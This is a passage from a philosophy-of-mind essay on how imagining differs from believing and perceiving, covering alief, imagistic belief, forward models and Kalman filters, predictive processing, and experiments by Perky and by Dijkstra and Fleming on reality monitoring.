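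The visitor can tremble without doubting that the glass is safe. Gendler compares her to someone watching a film about a murderous slime, who shrieks without believing that the slime could leave the screen. Gendler also describes flying to Baltimore without her wallet and borrowing cash from a friend. As she explained that she needed the money because she didn't have her wallet, she searched her bag for the wallet to put the cash in. She had not forgotten where it was, since she was talking about it as she searched.

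Gendler argues that alief is not imagining either, drawing on an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues. People watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles, and then chose which bottle to label as sugar and which to label "not sodium cyanide, not poison". The experimenter sweetened a drink with sugar from each bottle, and people were reluctant to drink the one made from the bottle with the cyanide label. Someone who imagines that a bottle contains poison represents it as containing poison, at least within what she imagines. Gendler thinks that these people did not represent the bottle that way even in imagination, since the label said the opposite, and that the mention of cyanide was enough to put them off.

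Egan worried that an alief may be no more than three familiar things happening together. Gendler replies that needing three terms to describe a state does not show that it is made up of three states. She suggests that aliefs may come first, and that beliefs, desires and imaginings develop out of them.

We probably don't need a new kind of state to explain the walkway case. The drop beneath the visitor's feet still looks dangerous when she knows that the glass is strong, just as the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal when she knows that they are equal. Fear can be a response to how things look. The cyanide label is a better case for Gendler, because the sugar doesn't look dangerous, but learned associations between words, feelings and habits may be enough to explain people's reluctance to eat it. To show that an alief is a single state, Gendler would need evidence that its parts depend on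 each other. If a sedative took away the visitor's fear and she still edged back towards the rim, the fear and the movement would look like separate responses.

Gendler says that, strictly speaking, alief lies "in another plane altogether" rather than halfway between imagining and believing, because it is not an attitude to a proposition.

### Images that are beliefs

A woman wants to put her cup on a shelf but isn't sure it will fit under the shelf above. She pictures the cup in place with a little space above the rim, and then puts it there. Myers gives a similar example in *Imaginative Beliefs*, about choosing a container for leftover soup. He argues that an image like this is itself a belief, not just something that leads to one.

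His main argument is that the image does what beliefs do. It responds to evidence, since she would have pictured the rim hitting the upper shelf if the cup had looked taller. She can reason from it, for example to work out that the saucer won't fit underneath. It also guides what she does with the cup.

"Image" describes the format of such a state and "belief" describes its attitude, so it would not be halfway between imagining and believing. A sentence can likewise be both French and true without being half of each. The woman's state is an imagining only in the format sense. It could not also be imagining in the attitude sense, because she would then have to be uncommitted to something she believes.

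One objection is that people can choose what to picture but not what to believe. Myers replies that the woman can choose to picture the cup jammed against the upper shelf, but not to make that picture respond to her evidence and guide her actions. The same is true of thoughts in words. She can say to herself that it is raining whenever she likes, but she can't choose to believe it.

Another objection is that there are two states, an image and a separate belief without imagery. Myers considers several forms of this view:

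- The separate belief might be that the image is accurate. But infants and some animals seem to solve problems by using imagery, and they probably don't have beliefs about the accuracy of their images.
- It might be a belief that the cup will fit, which she already had. But she pictured the cup because she didn't know whether it would fit.
- It might be a belief that the cup will fit, which she formed from the image. Myers says that this restates what needs explaining, namely how the image could produce the belief.
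- It might be an incomplete thought that the image completes, as Langland-Hassan proposes for the silver Arc de Triomphe. Myers replies that an image can be about a particular thing without any words, as a photograph is about Niagara Falls because of how it came to exist.

His third reply is the weakest. Seeing the cup on the shelf would also produce a belief that it fits, and most philosophers do not conclude that seeing is believing. An image based on good evidence might similarly produce a belief. So the woman may have one state that is both image and belief, or an image that causes a separate belief, and neither possibility requires an attitude between imagining and believing.

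### Religious credence

Suppose a churchgoer says that God is always watching her. She acts accordingly on Sundays, but on Monday she cheats on her expenses, which she would never do with her manager in the room. In *Religion as Make-Believe* (2023), Van Leeuwen argues that much of what religious people profess is not factual belief, the attitude she has to her manager's presence, but "religious credence", which he thinks works more like imagining. On his account, factual beliefs guide behaviour in every setting, give way to evidence and can't simply be chosen, whereas religious credences mostly guide behaviour in religious settings, are less vulnerable to evidence and are partly voluntary. People may hold religious credences to belong to a group. The churchgoer may still be sincere, because she can take her religion far more seriously than a child takes a pretend tea party.

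Her expenses are weak evidence on their own. Many smokers believe that smoking could kill them but smoke anyway. The theory also has to account for parents who relied on prayer instead of medical care when their children were seriously ill, including some whose children died. Assuming these parents wanted their children to live, their behaviour is much easier to explain if they held a factual belief that prayer would heal the children.

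Van Leeuwen can accept that some people hold religious claims as factual beliefs, since his theory is about a kind of attitude, not everything with religious content. The deaths then show that his account doesn't fit every believer, but they don't show how many it does fit. To find out, researchers would have to compare how the same people treat religious and ordinary claims across many settings, including some where a mistake would have bad consequences for them.

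### What "in between" can mean

Egan means that a delusion has some of the causes and effects of belief and some of those of imagining. Such a state need not be vague, because we could in principle list everything it does and doesn't do. But a state that shares features with two others isn't always partway between them. Liao and Doggett give the example of a painting that has been pierced all over. It has many holes, as a rabbit warren does, but it isn't partway between a painting and a warren. Egan's case for a distinct kind of state would be stronger if patients with different delusions showed the same effects of belief and lacked the same others.

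Sometimes there is also no definite answer to whether someone believes something. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives gradual forgetting as one example of in-between believing. Suppose the woman puts her cup in an unusual cupboard and slowly forgets where it is. For a few weeks she sometimes goes straight to it and sometimes has no idea where to look. There may be no exact day on which she stops believing it is there, but this doesn't mean she has a third kind of state in the meantime. Liao and Doggett note that there are borderline cases between most kinds of mental state, and that these cases are not a good enough reason to merge the kinds.

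Finally, a person can be in two ordinary states at once. Carrey could imagine that he was Kaufman while believing that there was a camera in front of him. The visitor to the Skywalk believes that the glass will hold, and the sight of the drop frightens her. Her fear and her belief are separate states, though her hesitant steps may look like the effect of one half-hearted belief. If somebody laid a thick carpet over the glass, she would probably stop trembling, but she would be just as sure as before that the walkway was safe.

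## Imagining as prediction by a forward model

When the woman pictures her cup tipping over the edge, the drop and the smash follow much as they would in her kitchen, without her having to decide on each stage. A separate store for imaginings, or a label on them, would explain why she doesn't fetch the dustpan, but not why the smash follows. Nichols and Stich say people draw conclusions from what they imagine with the same mechanisms they use on their beliefs. That works for sentence-like contents, but it is less clear how a rule for sentences could turn a picture of a tipping cup into a picture of a broken one. On one theory, the brain gets from one picture to the next with a mechanism it also uses to control movement.

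### Predicting feedback before it arrives

When the woman reaches for her cup and her arm starts to go wide, signals from her eyes and muscles take time to reach her brain and change the movement. Langland-Hassan (2011), in *A puzzle about visualization*, notes that people correct some grasping movements within 200 to 300 milliseconds, which is too fast to rely on those signals. Many researchers conclude that the brain predicts the feedback. As it sends a motor command to the arm, it sends a copy, called the efference copy, to a forward model. The model predicts how the arm will move and how the movement will feel, so the brain can start to correct a bad command before the real feedback arrives.

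In *The emulation theory of representation*, Grush (2004) calls a forward model an emulator. The simplest emulator would be a long table of past commands and what followed each. Grush assumes the brain more often uses a model with interacting parts. For example, one group of neurons might stand for the angle of the elbow and affect other groups the way that angle affects the rest of the arm.

An emulator also has to keep learning, because limbs grow and muscles weaken. Grush suggests that this could explain why amputees whose limb was paralysed for some time before they lost it often cannot move the phantom limb they still feel, while those who lost a working limb often can. During the paralysis, the emulator would have learned to predict the same sensation whatever the command to the limb. Grush admits that other cases of paralysis do not fit the pattern.

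### The two steps of a Kalman filter

Predictions and sensor readings both contain errors, so a good controller combines them. Grush models this with a Kalman filter, which he compares to navigating a ship. The crew work out where the ship should be from its last position, its engine speed and its rudder. Then they take bearings on landmarks or stars and correct their estimate. They should rely more on the prediction when the sea is calm and the bearings are poor, and less when currents are strong and the bearings are good.

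Grush (2002), in *An introduction to the main principles of emulation*, states the problem in symbols. They are easiest to follow when the whole situation reduces to one number, such as the position of the woman's hand along the table in centimetres.

- r(t) is the actual position of the hand at time t.
- V describes how the position changes if nothing acts on the hand. A resting hand stays where it is, so here V = 1.
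- e(t) is any predictable influence, here the motor command.
- n(t) is any unpredictable influence, such as a muscle twitch.
- S(t) is the sensor reading.
- O describes how the sensors turn positions into readings. Here they report centimetres directly, so O = 1.
- m(t) is the error in the reading.

The position and the reading are then:

r(t) = V × r(t − 1) + e(t) + n(t)

S(t) = O × r(t) + m(t)

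The brain has no direct access to r(t). It has only a state estimate, r\*(t), which it updates in two steps. In the prediction step it takes its last estimate and works out what the command should do, which gives a predicted position, r′(t):

r′(t) = V × r\*(t − 1) + e(t)

In the correction step it compares the reading it expected with the reading it got, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading:

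r\*(t) = r′(t) + K × [S(t) − O × r′(t)]

K is the gain, which in this simple case is the fraction of the mismatch that the brain uses to correct its prediction. It depends on how reliable the prediction and the sensors are. If the prediction's average squared error is 2 and the sensors' is 3, the gain is 2 ÷ (2 + 3), or 0.4.

Suppose the brain estimates that the hand is at 10 cm and sends a command to move it 2 cm. It predicts that the hand will be at 12 cm. The sensors measure 13 cm, so the mismatch is 1 cm, and the new estimate is 12 + 0.4 × 1 = 12.4 cm.

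Grush's main evidence that the brain does something like this is a 1995 study by Daniel Wolpert, Zoubin Ghahramani and Michael Jordan. People moved a hand they couldn't see and then judged where it was. They overestimated how far it had moved, and the overestimate grew with the duration of the movement up to about a second, then shrank. The Kalman filter explains this pattern if the brain has to rely on its forward model at first. The model's error builds up until signals from the arm arrive and begin to correct it.

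### Running the model offline

Grush makes two changes to his account of movement to explain imagery. He sets the gain to zero, so the senses have no effect on the emulator, and he has the brain keep the command from reaching the muscles. The woman's hand is resting at an estimated 12.4 cm, and she imagines moving it 2 cm and then another 2 cm. The model predicts 14.4 cm and then 16.4 cm. Her hand has not moved, and the brain's estimate of its actual position is still 12.4 cm.

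Grush argues that imagining a movement requires a forward model, though some researchers think activity in the brain's motor centres is enough. He compares motor activity alone to a pilot moving her hands and feet without an aircraft or a flight simulator. Her movements would not produce any instrument readings. Similarly, something has to turn a command to raise an arm into the feeling of the arm going up.

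The theory fits several findings about imagery. Mark Wexler and his colleagues asked people to rotate shapes in their minds while twisting a handle. They did much better when the twist went the same way as the imagined rotation, as we would expect if imagining a rotation involves a held-back command to turn something. Martha Farah and her colleagues studied a woman before and after surgeons removed one of her occipital lobes, which process vision at the back of the brain. She imagined walking towards a bus until its ends reached the edges of her imagined view. After the operation, they reached the edges when she was farther away, which suggests that her imagined view had narrowed.

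In a commentary published with Grush's article, Valérie Gaveau, Michel Desmurget and Pierre Baraduc offer another explanation of the handle experiment. The real twist may make the brain predict a view that conflicts with the one the person is trying to imagine. They also mention patients whose vision is badly damaged but whose visual imagery is intact. These cases suggest that seeing and imagining share less than they do in Murphy, a robot described below. They do not rule out a shared mechanism, because the damage could affect only a part that imagery does not need.

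Opher Donchin and Amir Raz, two other commentators, object to the use of the Kalman filter outside motor control. In a Kalman filter, the gain depends on the quality of the signals. The woman can picture moving her hand while she looks at it in a bright room. A filter would give her sensory signals a lot of weight because their quality is excellent, but imagining requires it to give them none. Donchin and Raz think imagining therefore needs a gate that shuts the signals out, instead of a filter that weighs them. They add that controlling a movement requires a fast forward model, even if it is rough, while imagining a movement requires an accurate one, even if it is slow.

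Grush replied that gating would suit some applications better, and that his theory does not depend on the Kalman filter, which is only a clear example of it. This saves the theory but makes it more complicated, because if imagining requires a gate, it is not just perceiving with the gain turned down, and the brain must have some way of controlling when the gate closes.

### What "not held true" amounts to

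The woman does not hold it true that her hand is at 16.4 cm. The fact that 16.4 is a prediction does not explain this, because 12 was a prediction too, and her brain used it to guide her arm before the reading of 13 came in. People also believe predictions in the ordinary sense, as when someone hears that it will rain and takes an umbrella.

An estimate can be held true even when nothing corrects it, so a lack of correction doesn't explain why the imagined 16.4 is not held true. Suppose the numbers are feet from the kitchen door. The lights fail when the woman is 12.4 feet into the room, and she takes two steps of 2 feet each. She can see nothing that would correct her estimate, so the gain is zero. Her brain calculates 14.4 and then 16.4, exactly as it did when she imagined moving her hand. But this time she is committed to the result. She reaches for the worktop, and if her steps were shorter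 than she thought, she is wrong about where she is. The people in the 1995 study were also committed to their early estimates, before any feedback had arrived.

| | Command | Sensor reading | Prediction | Estimate of actual position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving with feedback | +2, carried out | 13 | 12 | 12.4 |
| Imagining, first move | +2, held back | Shut out | 14.4 | 12.4 |
| Imagining, second move | +2, held back | Shut out | 16.4 | 12.4 |
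| In the dark, first step | +2, carried out | None | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| In the dark, second step | +2, carried out | None | 16.4 | 16.4 |

The table shows two differences between imagining and walking in the dark. When the woman imagines, her body does not carry out the command, and the estimate of her actual position does not change.

The absence of movement cannot be what makes a state an imagining rather than an estimate. Suppose a woman's eyes are shut and an injection has numbed and paralysed her arm without her knowing it. If she tries to move her hand 2 cm, her brain may well estimate that it has moved although it has stayed still. She would then have a mistaken estimate, not an imagining. Grush could answer that the injection blocked the command at the nerve, whereas in imagining the brain itself holds the command back. But a child at a pretend tea party moves her arm to pour imaginary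 tea. Her brain has not held back the command, yet she is only imagining that the cup is filling.

Her next real movement can show whether her brain has kept the imagined position separate from its estimate of where her hand is. Suppose she actually moves her hand 1 cm. Her forward model should start from 12.4 and predict 13.4. If it started from 16.4 and predicted 17.4, her brain would be treating the imagined moves as real, and she would probably miss the cup.

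Grush's two changes do not guarantee this separation. The filter he describes has one running estimate. If it runs for two more steps with the senses shut out and the commands held back, 16.4 replaces 12.4, and the filter no longer has a record of where the hand is. The brain would have to keep a copy of the old estimate, run a second model, or get the estimate back from the senses afterwards. Grush says the brain probably has many emulators, so a second model is possible, but he also thinks seeing and visual imagery share at least some emulators.

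In 1988, Bartlett Mel described Murphy, a robot with a jointed arm and a video camera that fed a grid of 64 by 64 units. While the arm moved, the grid learned how each command changed the picture. Murphy could then take the arm and camera offline and try out commands on the grid until the image of the hand reached its target without hitting an obstacle. It then reconnected the arm and camera, got its estimate of the arm's actual position back from its sensors, and carried out the successful sequence.

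Murphy used the same grid for the camera's picture and the imagined one. While Murphy was offline, the grid could show the hand touching the target when the real hand was nowhere near it. This did no harm, because nothing used that picture to control the real arm. If the camera had failed when Murphy reconnected it, the grid would have kept showing the hand at the target, and nothing else in the grid would have indicated the error. So a system can separate an imagined position from its state estimate by using the two differently, even if it stores them in the same place.

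The imagined position has to stay separate from everything the woman relies on about the actual world, including what she expects to happen in it, and not just from her estimate of the present. A forecast of rain tomorrow is separate from any estimate of today's weather, yet people believe it. Similarly, if she has decided to move her hand 4 cm, she may believe that it will soon be at 16.4, but if she is idly imagining the same movement, she has no such belief. This separation is quarantine again, and a forward model does not explain it. The model explains how her brain arrives at 16.4, but her brain would arrive at the same number whether or not she was going to rely on it.

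### Believing the conditional

The woman does not believe that her hand is at 16.4 cm, but she probably believes that two moves of 2 cm would bring it there. Similarly, she believes that her cup would fall if pushed, but not that it is falling. If she makes both moves and her hand reaches only 15 cm, she was wrong about what the moves would do, though not about where her hand was while she imagined them.

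Nichols and Stich also hold that imagining gives people conditional beliefs. In *On Choosing What to Imagine*, Langland-Hassan illustrates this with someone who imagines that people colonise the moon and infers what would follow. If she later learns that there is a colony, she can combine this news with her conditional belief and come to believe the consequences.

Such beliefs also let an imagined outcome affect what people do. The woman moves the cup away from the edge because she believes that it would fall if pushed and that her son might push it.

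In his 2011 paper, Langland-Hassan argues that visualising something may itself be a belief of this conditional kind. Suppose someone pictures a foot drawn back from a ball, adds a command to swing the foot forward, and then pictures the foot striking the ball. On this view, the whole sequence is a belief that swinging a foot that way leads to striking the ball that way, and neither image is true or false on its own. He compares it to adding 245 and 342 in one's head, where working out the sum is already judging that the answer is 587 and requires no pretending.

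He tentatively prefers to say that visualising is believing, but he considers two alternatives. The first is that visualising is a commitment about how such scenes unfold that causes a belief without being one, much as seeing does. The second is that the images represent the ball as actually there, in which case they are nearly always false and the brain has to keep them from controlling action. He rejects the second because people do not normally behave as if the things they visualise were present. It would also mean that people get true beliefs about what would happen from a series of false representations.

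### Free and informative

Langland-Hassan came to this view through a puzzle. People can imagine what they like, but they also use imagining to find things out, such as whether a couch will fit through a door. If someone chooses everything that happens in her image, she can only get out of it what she put in, which *On Choosing What to Imagine* compares to handing yourself a dollar. If she does not choose what happens, it is hard to see how she is free to imagine what she likes.

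He proposes that people choose where to start and a forward model, or something like it, supplies what comes next. The woman chooses to picture the couch turned on its end, but not whether the top of it then hits the door frame. Imagining would also be reliable if it replayed recorded experience, but then people could not picture anything new, including the couch in a doorway it has never been through.

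She can also intervene again at any point. She might imagine letting go of a baseball and seeing it shoot up into the sky, even though she doesn't think this would happen. On Langland-Hassan's account, she has stopped working out what a dropped ball does and started working out what would happen if a ball flew upwards. In his longer example, a glass falls and shatters, and the pieces melt together into a bird that flies away. What he knows about glasses and birds governs the fall, the shattering and the flight, but he decides, perhaps without noticing, that the pieces will become a bird.

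This is a good explanation of how people can learn from imagining, since they learn from the steps they do not choose. It is less clear that those steps always commit them to anything. Langland-Hassan argues that if visualising involved no commitment, we could not explain why some visualised outcomes lead to beliefs and others do not. But the difference could depend on whether the person trusts her model in that case. Suppose the woman pictures her cup falling as things fall in cartoons, hanging in the air for a moment before it drops. She follows a rule for what comes next, but she will not conclude anything about real cups. Langland-Hassan can say that she is committed to a claim about cartoons, but an opponent can say that the same kind of process produces a belief when she trusts the rule and only an image when she does not.

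### Falling balls and immortal elves

Researchers introduced forward models to explain how the brain predicts the effects of its own commands. But the woman can picture her cup falling when she is not doing anything to it. Langland-Hassan gives the example of a basketball rolling off a high bookshelf. People who picture this while sitting still automatically picture the ball bouncing, without using a motor command. He concludes that imagining must also draw on stored knowledge of how different kinds of objects behave.

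Grush's theory includes emulators of the surroundings as well as of the body. In his symbols, e(t) would be zero and the prediction would depend entirely on V. For the basketball, V would have to contain what the person knows about balls, gravity and floors, and Grush says very little about how it does. Wexler, in a commentary on Grush's article, finds it hard to see what an emulator of the surroundings has in common with one of the body beyond the general idea of prediction. He suggests that people who picture an object moving may unknowingly imagine acting on it themselves. This could be true when people mentally rotate a shape, but it seems less likely when they imagine a ball rolling off a shelf by itself.

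Other imaginings have contents that no sensory model could represent. A reader of *The Lord of the Rings* who imagines that elves live forever is not predicting any sensation. Grush's theory can go some way towards explaining such cases, because his emulators can represent more than appearances. A model of the surroundings can include a predator hidden behind a rock, although a picture of the scene would show only the rock. But "forever" and "none of them" do not refer to objects with locations. When the commentators Wang and Yang pointed out that emulators cannot explain certain logical operations, Grush agreed. He thinks a further system draws inferences from the models that emulators provide.

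So a forward model may produce much of what people picture and feel when they imagine, but attitude imagining includes more than that. The requirement of separation applies whatever mechanism produces the imagining. For example, a reader who imagines immortal elves must keep that thought separate from the information she relies on about the actual world.

### Perceiving as constrained imagining

Grush describes perception as "a controlled hallucination process", a phrase he credits to Ramesh Jain. He means that the brain's model of its surroundings is always running, and that the senses constrain it instead of building a picture from nothing. Andy Clark develops a similar idea in *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016), a book about predictive processing. According to this theory, the brain has a generative model of how things in the world cause sensory signals. It uses the model to predict those signals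 and revises its predictions when they turn out wrong. Seeing a cup means settling on the hypothesis that a cup is there, because it best predicts the incoming signals. Clark argues that a creature that perceives this way already has most of what it needs to imagine, since it can use the same model to simulate a cup when there isn't one.

If perceiving and imagining are so alike, the theory needs a way to tell them apart. The obvious candidate is precision, the weight that the brain gives to mismatches between its predictions and its senses. But precision plays the same role as the gain in a Kalman filter, so it faces the same counterexample. The brain would give these mismatches little weight when someone imagines, but it should also give little weight to the woman's visual input when the lights fail, and she still has beliefs about where she is.

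Michael Kirchhoff, in *Predictive Processing, Perceiving and Imagining* (2018), accepts that perceiving and imagining overlap deeply but thinks they still differ. He defends what he calls an ecological-enactive view, which ties perceiving to a creature's active dealings with its surroundings. This may well distinguish seeing a cup from picturing one, but it does not distinguish a woman who hears a crash and believes her cup is broken from one who idly pictures it broken, because neither is looking at the cup.

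Max Jones and Sam Wilkinson's *From Prediction to Imagination* (2020) is also about how well the framework can account for imagining. Daniel Williams uses it in *Imaginative Constraints and Generative Models* (2021) to answer Langland-Hassan's puzzle. He argues that generative models constrain sensory imagining better than forward models do, because they represent causes and effects in general. This accounts well for the basketball. But Williams wants to explain how people can learn from what they imagine, and a good model of causes would produce the same bouncing ball whether someone believed that a ball was falling or was daydreaming.

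A defender of predictive processing could instead appeal to probability, since the woman's 10% credence that the cup will fall commits her to a view about how likely the fall is, and her image of the fall does not. But this works only if generating the image does not raise her credence. The brain still has to keep what it imagines separate from its estimate of what will happen, as does any artificial agent that plans with a learned world model.

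### Predicted sensations and hallucinated voices

Comparing predicted with actual feedback could also help the brain recognise what it has caused. When the two match, the brain dampens the sensation, which is a common explanation of why people find it hard to tickle themselves. Christopher Frith and others have proposed that this comparison fails in some people with schizophrenia, making them feel that someone else is moving their limbs. Supporters of this comparator account extend it to hallucinated voices, suggesting that the patient's brain fails to predict the result of his own silent speech, so the words seem to come from another person.

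Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and her colleagues tested the idea with touch in 2000. Either the participant, using the right hand, or the experimenter moved a device that stroked the participant's left palm. Healthy people rated the touch as less intense and less tickly when they produced it themselves. So did psychiatric patients who neither heard voices nor felt that others controlled them. Patients with either or both of those symptoms rated the two kinds of touch about the same.

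The account predicts this result, but being touched on the palm is very different from hearing a voice. A 2025 study by Thomas Whitford and colleagues tested something more similar. Participants imagined saying a syllable at the moment they heard one through headphones. In healthy people, the brain responded less to the sound when the two syllables matched than when they didn't, but in patients who had recently heard voices, it responded more. This supports the comparator account, though a difference between groups does not show that failed predictions cause the voices. The account also doesn't explain why a voice seems to belong to a particular person. Philip Corlett and others propose a rival explanation, that hallucinations come from expectations so strong that they outweigh the senses.

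Even if the comparator account is right about voices, it concerns whether a person produced something, which is different from whether she believes it is real. When the woman asks aloud where her cup is, her brain predicts the sound of her voice and dampens it, but she still rightly believes the sound is real. When a tune she did not choose and can't stop runs through her head, she may not feel that she is producing it, but she doesn't believe that music is playing around her.

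## How the brain tells imagined from perceived things

Imagining uses many of the same brain processes as seeing, so when the woman pictures a couch in her hallway, she needs some way to tell that she is not looking at one. Psychologists call this reality monitoring, the ability to distinguish internally generated signals or memories from those caused by the outside world.

In their 2026 analysis, Dijkstra and colleagues consider the possibility that the brain copies only what it needs for the occasion, such as the couch and the door, into a separate system for imagining. This would take fewer resources than duplicating the whole perceptual system. They compare such a copy to a photograph of a video game's screen, which records the state of the game but not its rules, so nobody can use it to find out what happens next. The perceptual system already has the rules, and brain scans and recordings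 from single neurons suggest that people use it to imagine as well as to see.

Even if the brain had separate systems for imagining and perceiving, part of the problem would remain. The woman pictures the couch to decide whether to buy it, so some information from her imagining would still have to reach her decisions, and the brain would have to control which information got through.

Dijkstra and colleagues conclude that the brain has to weigh several imperfect cues to tell that the couch is imagined, and that it weighs them differently for different tasks. One possible cue is missing detail, since imagining might use only part of the visual system. The woman needs the couch's shape to find out whether it fits, but not its colour. If people never imagined colours, any colour would be a sign that they were seeing. But people often do imagine colours, and fine detail can be useful. Someone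 who has been ill after a meal may want to avoid other foods that look or taste like it, and imagining how the meal looked and tasted helps her recognise them. Another possible cue is an extra signal that comes with imagining, such as a sign that the person is controlling the image. But some images come to mind involuntarily, and people also exert control when they pay attention to something in front of them.

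### Perky's tomato

*How our brain distinguishes imagination and reality* (Dijkstra, 2023) describes a 1910 experiment by the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky. She asked people to look at a spot and imagine an object there, such as a tomato, while a hidden lantern projected a faint matching shape onto the same spot. None of the participants noticed that the shapes were projected. They described them as their own mental images, although some were surprised to find that they were imagining a banana standing on end. One said she would have thought the object was real if she had not known she was imagining it.

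Philosophers have often taken Perky's experiment to show that seeing and visualising feel alike. In 2012, Robert Hopkins objected that her participants were looking at pictures rather than objects, so we may learn little about ordinary seeing from their mistake. Bence Nanay replied that people see things in pictures by much the same psychological processes as they see things face to face. His reply is convincing for these pictures, since the participants didn't know that there was a picture in front of them. But the projections were extremely faint, so the experiment shows at most that very weak seeing can pass for visualising. The participant's remark about knowing that she was imagining also suggests that some participants had an experience that seemed real, and explained it away because of what Perky had told them.

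Later experiments gave mixed results. Sydney Segal asked people to imagine the New York skyline while she projected a faint tomato, and some reported imagining the skyline at sunset. Nanay told Quanta Magazine that perception and imagination can sometimes "quite literally mix" (*Is It Real or Imagined?*, 2023). Segal and Vincent Fusella also found that people became worse at detecting faint signals while they imagined something, particularly when the signal and the imagined thing involved the same sense. But *The Generative Adversarial Brain* (Gershman, 2019) cites other work in which imagining a stimulus made it easier to detect.

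The disagreement may be partly because most later experiments tested each person many times, and people who have discovered that a real stimulus might appear start looking for it. Perky's participants had no such suspicion, and in 1910 few people would have thought of a hidden projector. The strength of the stimulus matters too. *Perceptual reality monitoring* (Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming, 2022) notes that people make Perky's mistake only when the stimulus is barely strong enough to see.

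### One chance to be fooled

In a 2023 study, Dijkstra and the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming showed each participant real stripes on only one trial, to avoid making them suspicious. People watched a patch of flickering noise on their own computers and imagined a pattern of stripes in it, leaning left for some people and right for others. They did this ten times, rating the vividness of their image from 1 to 5 each time. On the tenth trial, real stripes gradually appeared in the noise until they were barely visible, either leaning the same way as the imagined stripes or at right angles to them, depending on the participant. After the vividness rating on that trial, Dijkstra and Fleming asked whether there had been stripes on the screen or whether any stripes had been imaginary.

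They compared three hypotheses:

- Separation: the brain keeps imagined and perceived signals apart, so what people imagine makes no difference to whether they think the stripes are real.
- Explaining away: the brain discounts any signal that matches what the person intends to imagine, much as it dampens the feeling of a self-produced touch in the comparator account.
- Mixing: the brain adds imagined and perceived signals together and judges that something is there if the total exceeds a certain level, which Dijkstra and Fleming call the reality threshold.

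An invented example shows how mixing works. Suppose a person judges stripes to be real whenever the strength of a signal exceeds a threshold of 2, and random noise varies that strength with a standard deviation of 1. Imagining stripes produces a signal of 1 on average. If the screen shows only noise, the total exceeds 2 whenever the noise adds more than one standard deviation, so the person wrongly judges the stripes real about 16% of the time. Now suppose the screen also shows faint stripes, tilted the same way as the imagined ones, which add another 1. The average total is then 2, so the person judges the stripes real on half of the trials.

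With no imagery, the faint stripes would average 1 and people would judge them real 16% of the time, as often as they would be fooled by imagery alone. The total does not show whether it came from imagery, the stripes or both.

The same numbers show how the three hypotheses differ. In each, the stripes on the screen add 1 to their own total, and imagined stripes at a different angle add nothing to it.

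| Hypothesis | Signal when the imagined stripes match | Judged real, matching | Judged real, not matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| Explaining away | 1 − 1 = 0 | 2% | 16% |
| Mixing | 1 + 1 = 2 | 50% | 16% |

In the experiment, 41% of the 146 people with matching imagery judged that the stripes were real, compared with 25% of the 126 people whose imagery did not match. In the matching group, people who thought the stripes were real rated their image on that trial as more vivid (3.12 on average) than people who thought they had imagined the stripes (2.16). Mixing also predicts this difference, because the real stripes make the image seem stronger. Separation predicts no difference in vividness, and explaining away predicts more vivid images among the people who thought they had imagined the stripes.

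The participants might have misunderstood the rating and described the real stripes instead of their mental image. Dijkstra and Fleming therefore ran a second experiment in which the tenth trial showed only noise. Forty of the 339 participants, about 12%, still said that there had been stripes. These participants had rated their mental images at 2.80 on average, compared with 2.29 for the others.

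These percentages depend on how faint the stripes were, so they don't estimate how often people confuse imagination with reality in ordinary life. In an earlier run with fainter stripes, only 12% of people said the stripes were real. Perky's mistake was still common, as 59% of the matching group attributed real stripes to imagination. But imagining the same stripes made people less likely to make this mistake.

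Perky's sample was small, so the effect she found may not exist. Dijkstra and Fleming also suggest that her participants had a higher threshold because they had no reason to expect a picture on the wall. In the invented example, raising the threshold from 2 to 3 reduces "real" judgements about the matching stripes from 50% to 16%, without the brain having to discount anything.

One finding from the first experiment is harder to explain with a fixed threshold. In the matching group, people who failed to recognise the real stripes had reported more vivid images on the earlier trials (2.48) than people who recognised them (2.11). If everyone had the same threshold, people with vivid imagery should have crossed it more easily. People with vivid imagery may have learned to set a higher threshold. Those who failed to recognise the real stripes were also slightly worse at telling the two kinds of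 stripes apart, so they may have seen less of them.

Using the strength of an experience to judge whether something is real resembles Hume's account of belief as a lively idea. In *The Fine Line Between Reality and Imaginary* (Nautilus, 2021), Dijkstra says one of her earlier studies supports Hume. But the study's evidence is about how people recognise perceptions, not what belief is.

### Where the signals meet

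The threshold is useful because mental images are normally weaker than visual perceptions. In their 2022 review, Dijkstra and colleagues attribute this to the direction signals travel. When the woman sees a cup, signals from her eyes reach the primary visual cortex, then areas that respond to more complex features. When she imagines one, signals start in these later areas and travel back. The backward connections mostly adjust the activity of neurons that are already firing, whereas the forward ones can make neurons fire. Neurons in the later areas also respond to larger parts of the scene, so the signals they send back are less precise.

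In their 2023 study, Dijkstra and Fleming reanalysed brain scans of 35 people who had rated either how vividly they imagined something or how clearly they saw it. Activity in three frontal regions, including the anterior insula, varied with both ratings. A computer program trained on activity in these regions to distinguish clear from unclear sights could also distinguish vivid from faint mental images, and vice versa. However, it was right only 52 or 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The brain may therefore use a common measure of strength for imagined and seen things, but this evidence is weak.

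A study that Dijkstra and other colleagues published in the journal Neuron in 2025 looked for the combined signal itself. People looked for faint lines while they also imagined lines. Live Science's *Strikingly simple 'dial' in the brain* reports that the study focused on the fusiform gyrus, a long ridge that is active both when people see things and when they imagine them. The level of activity there was related to whether people judged the lines to be real. Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* describes this activity as a reality signal. When people took imagined lines for real ones, activity increased in both the fusiform gyrus and the anterior insula, according to Popular Science's *How does your brain know something is real?*

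This is what we would expect if the fusiform gyrus carried the total and the insula helped to compare it with the threshold. In their commentary *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, Nakamura and Lau (2025) similarly write that higher brain regions monitor signals in the fusiform gyrus. But brain scans cannot easily show whether the activity or the judgement came first. The 2022 review suggests that once the brain has classed a signal as real, it may strengthen that signal in the sensory areas. Strong activity in the fusiform gyrus could then be partly a result of the judgement instead of its cause. Researchers could test this by changing the activity directly and seeing whether people's judgements changed with it.

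In *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality, And When It Fails*, Tombs suggests that the findings could help explain what goes wrong in schizophrenia. The explanation will depend on whether patients who hallucinate have unusually strong signals or an unusually low threshold. Either would make them mistake more of what they imagine for reality, but the two would probably need different treatments.

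### Mistaken and sure of it

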